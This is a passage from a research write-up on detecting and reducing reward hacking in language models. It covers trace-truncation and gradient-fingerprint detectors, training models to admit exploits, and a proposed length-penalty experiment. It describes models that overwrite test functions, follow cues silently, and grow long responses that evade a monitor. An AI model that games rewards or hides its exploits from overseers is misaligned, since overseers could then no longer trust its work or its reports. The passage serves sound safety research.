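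TRACE doesn't work when a model writes no reasoning to cut. Wang et al. had to leave out a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model because it exploited the reward without writing any reasoning. They had capped its responses at 600 tokens but hadn't penalised length below that.

TRACE also needs access to the reward. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) avoids this by comparing the forced early answers with the model's own final answer. The method separated honest reasoning from hinted reasoning well on 50 pairs of grade-school maths problems, but the hints were in the prompt and the model hadn't learned to exploit them in training.

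### Gradient fingerprints

A detector could also use the model's internal computation. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient of each trace, which is the direction in which training would move the model's weights to make that trace more likely. The method computes the gradient for a small set of added weights in five layers and compresses it to 1,024 numbers, called a fingerprint. An algorithm then sorts the fingerprints into two clusters, and a strong language model reads 16 examples from each to decide which cluster contains the exploits.

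The method, GRIFT, scored an F1 of about 0.8 on code with leaked solutions, compared with about 0.6 for TRACE and 0.1 for a trace reader. On logic questions where a model could guess from the options, the scores were about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. On maths, GRIFT scored 0.77 early in training but 0.16 by step 20, when more than 90% of rollouts were exploits. With so few honest rollouts left, the algorithm no longer separated them correctly from the exploits.

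GRIFT doesn't require a model to admit anything, but a judge must be able to interpret a few traces. In the coding runs, the language model judge rated nearly all of its examples from the "honest" cluster as honest, though tests with wrong hints showed that only 55–59% of that cluster was. The judge still picked the right cluster because the other one was far worse. If every trace read "Edit file, run tests", a judge could learn little from them, and a developer would probably have to label the examples by rerunning the original tests.

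The exploits and honest solutions in these experiments were also about the same length. A penalty that made exploits much shorter could change how the fingerprints cluster, and it isn't obvious whether that would help.

GRIFT can reduce exploits as well as detect them. Wang, Pham and colleagues stopped a maths training run partway through, used GRIFT to remove suspected exploits from a set of the model's successful responses, and trained the model on the rest. Its accuracy without usable hints rose from 30.5% to 37.1%. Filtering with TRACE instead gave 35.0%, and continuing the original training gave 5.7%.

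### Teaching a model to admit exploits first

Another approach is to train the model to admit what influenced its answers before it learns any exploits. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call this verbalization fine-tuning. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small chat model, multiple-choice questions with cues that pointed to a wrong answer. When a cue changed the model's answer and the model didn't admit this in its reasoning, they had Claude edit the reasoning to say that the cue was responsible. They then trained the model to imitate the edited reasoning.

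The model then went through reinforcement learning with a flawed reward. On 90% of the questions, it earned reward for the wrong answer that the cue pointed to. The model had learned to admit only two of the seven kinds of cue, and the table shows results for the other five. One comparison model had no special preparation, and the other had first learned to ignore cues.

| Preparation | Admissions before reinforcement learning | Admissions after | Undetected exploits after |
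|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Learned to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Learned to admit cues | 43% | 94% | 6% |

Undetected exploits are a share of all responses, calculated as

(1 − share of exploits admitted) × share of responses that follow the cue

All three models ended up following the cues almost every time, so nearly all of the difference came from how often they admitted it. Learning to ignore the cues worked at first, but the reward soon undid it. The reward didn't conflict with learning to admit using them, since an admitted exploit earned as much as a silent one.

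The admissions became less useful during reinforcement learning. At first, the model often named both the cued answer and the one it would otherwise have chosen, but after training it mostly wrote things like "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C." Late in training it also admitted to cues almost every time, whether or not they had changed its answer. Turpin and colleagues add that a habit of discussing exploits could lead a model to find complicated ones it would otherwise have missed.

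### Would a length penalty undo the habit?

The reward in this experiment had no length term, so the result doesn't show whether the habit would persist under a length penalty. There is reason to doubt that it would, because the model could follow these cues without any reasoning and so would have lost no reward by leaving out the admission.

There would also have been silent exploits for training to reinforce. The model made eight attempts at each question, and about 6% of its responses were still silent at the end. If each response were equally likely to be silent, about 39% of the groups of eight would contain at least one silent response. Each step had 256 questions, 90% of them with cues, so a length penalty could favour silence in about 90 groups per step, provided the silent response was also shorter.

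The penalty would probably remove other text first, such as the discussion of each answer option. But Arora and Zanette's standardised penalty doesn't weaken as responses get shorter, so it could still remove the admission later.

A developer could exempt a model's disclosure of an exploit from the length penalty. For example, the model might have a separate field for reporting anything that influenced its answer, with a fixed allowance of 50 tokens that the penalty ignores. Leaving the field blank would then not reduce the penalty. This is an inference from how the reward works. Even with the exemption, a model might fill the field with a stock phrase.

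Yan and Hewitt tried another way to encourage models to admit exploits, without needing examples of the exploit. They showed a language model rollouts with high and low rewards and asked it to describe what seemed to be rewarded. They kept the description that most helped an untrained model score well and included it in the prompt during training. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. On the coding task, one trace included the words "We need to produce buggy solution".

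With a length penalty, a model could read such a description in the prompt and act on it without repeating it. A developer could still read the description and learn that the reward favoured buggy code.

### Choices open to developers

**Removing exploitable tests** has the most direct support. When researchers trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems without the `run_tests()` loophole described earlier, its exploit rate stayed at about zero. Loopholes are hard to find, but Wang et al. showed that TRACE can help. They split responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare the groups, and the model identified the leaked problem IDs.

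**Penalising detected exploits** also worked in the LeetCode environment, but the result depends on the size of the penalty. A correct solution earned 3.5 points and a wrong one in the right format earned 0.5. The penalty reduced the reward for a detected exploit to 0.5. With a 90% accurate detector, an exploit still earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, more than an honest failure, and one of the runs ended with a high rate of exploits. *hacktrace* (2026) reports the same problem at one penalty setting, where a cheating pass kept a reward of 0.56 and a failure earned about −0.08. On problems where no honest solution could pass the visible tests, cheating still earned the model the most reward.

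In one LeetCode run that used a language model to detect exploits, responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the detector was much less accurate on long responses. A length penalty might have prevented the model from evading detection this way, although nobody added one to those runs.

One option, inferred from the reward arithmetic, is to **penalise length only where the grader is trusted**. A developer could shorten reasoning on maths problems with verified answers and leave length out of the reward for coding tasks with weak tests. The penalty would then never directly favour a silent exploit over an explained one. However, brevity learned on one task can carry over to others. Training for brevity on maths alone made Qwen3-4B less thorough on a spelling check, so it might also leave some explanations out of its coding traces.

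**Asking follow-up questions** after the answer lets a developer keep ordinary traces short and generate extra text only for a sample being checked. The evidence for this method is mixed. When Beigi and colleagues questioned their coding model, its answers showed an understanding of loopholes that was partly missing from its traces. But in the MMLU experiment, models trained with a length penalty became better at admitting to a hint only in cases where the trace had already mentioned it, so this improvement does little to help detect silent exploits. Developers should also keep follow-up answers out of the reward, since penalizing confessions could train the model to stop making them.

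**Using a smaller model at higher effort** could give similar performance with more written reasoning, because a less capable model probably has to write down steps that a larger one can do without writing them down. But exploit rates rose with effort in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests, so this switch might produce more exploits along with better explanations. The extra tokens could also cancel out the savings from running a smaller model.

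### An experiment to separate the causes

The LeetCode environment is good for testing whether a length penalty teaches a model to exploit the reward without writing it down. It is open, and the model learns the exploit from the reward, without being told to cheat. Before training, Qwen3-4B tried to overwrite the test function in only 0.09% of responses. Experimenters can identify and count the exploits with a full set of hidden tests, without relying on the reasoning trace.

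The original researchers turned off the model's reasoning to save money and limited responses to 1,536 tokens. An experimenter reusing their environment would have to turn reasoning back on and raise the limit until the model rarely reached it.

The experiment would test a simple exploit and one that takes several steps, each with and without a length penalty. The simple exploit is the existing one. In the multi-step version, overwriting the tests would work only if the function's name ended in a number that the model had to calculate from the prompt. The calculation would differ for each problem so that the model couldn't learn one name and reuse it. This borrows Wang et al.'s idea of hiding a hint in a sum.

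Each run would start without a length penalty and continue until, say, half of its rollouts were exploits. The experimenter would then copy the model, train one copy with the penalty and one without, and compare them. Starting the penalty at this point keeps it from affecting whether the model finds the exploit. Five random starting points for each exploit would give ten initial runs and twenty continuations. The repeats matter because results in this environment varied a lot between runs.

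Everything else should stay the same, including the KL penalty, which alone can cause models to leave exploits unmentioned. Setting it to zero would be simplest. The training algorithm shouldn't divide by response length or by the standard deviation of the rewards, since either would change the length pressure.

At each checkpoint, the experimenter would record:

- the share of rollouts that exploit the tests, according to the hidden tests
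- the share of those exploits that the trace discloses, with comments in the code counted separately
- the average length of the traces
- how often the exploit still works when the model has to answer with no trace.

The last measurement tests whether a penalty removes only reasoning that the model no longer needs. If so, disclosure should fall only after the model can carry out the exploit without writing out its reasoning.

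The experimenter would also repeat Little's comparison with randomly shortened traces, using traces from just before the split. Suppose 60% of the original traces disclose the exploit, each in a single sentence, and the penalty cuts traces to a quarter of their length. Random deletion to that length would leave about 15% disclosing it. If only 5% of the penalised model's traces disclosed it, training would have removed admissions faster than other text. If 40% did, training would have mostly spared them.

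The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Disclosure with the penalty | Disclosure without it | Compared with random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The penalty removes reasoning that the exploit no longer needs | Falls early for the simple exploit, later or not at all for the other | Stays high | Lower for the simple exploit |
| The penalty removes all kinds of text equally | Falls for both exploits | Stays high | About the same |
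| The penalty removes repetition first | Changes little | Stays high | Higher |
| Simple exploits go silent with practice alone | Falls for the simple exploit | Falls just as much | No clear prediction |

If disclosure fell by about the same amount in both copies, the penalty couldn't be the main cause. If it fell further in the copy with the penalty, the difference would estimate how much the penalty added.

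Testing whether length pressure makes exploits more common would require separate runs with the penalty on from the start. The clearest evidence would come from problems the model can already solve honestly, such as the roughly 20% of training problems that Qwen3-4B solved beforehand. The experimenter would need to check that the exploit was shorter than the honest solution, because writing a new test function takes tokens too.

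A few more runs with the length penalty but no loophole would show what honest reasoning looks like when it is short. If those traces scored much lower on TRACE than the short exploits did, developers could keep using TRACE on models trained to be brief.
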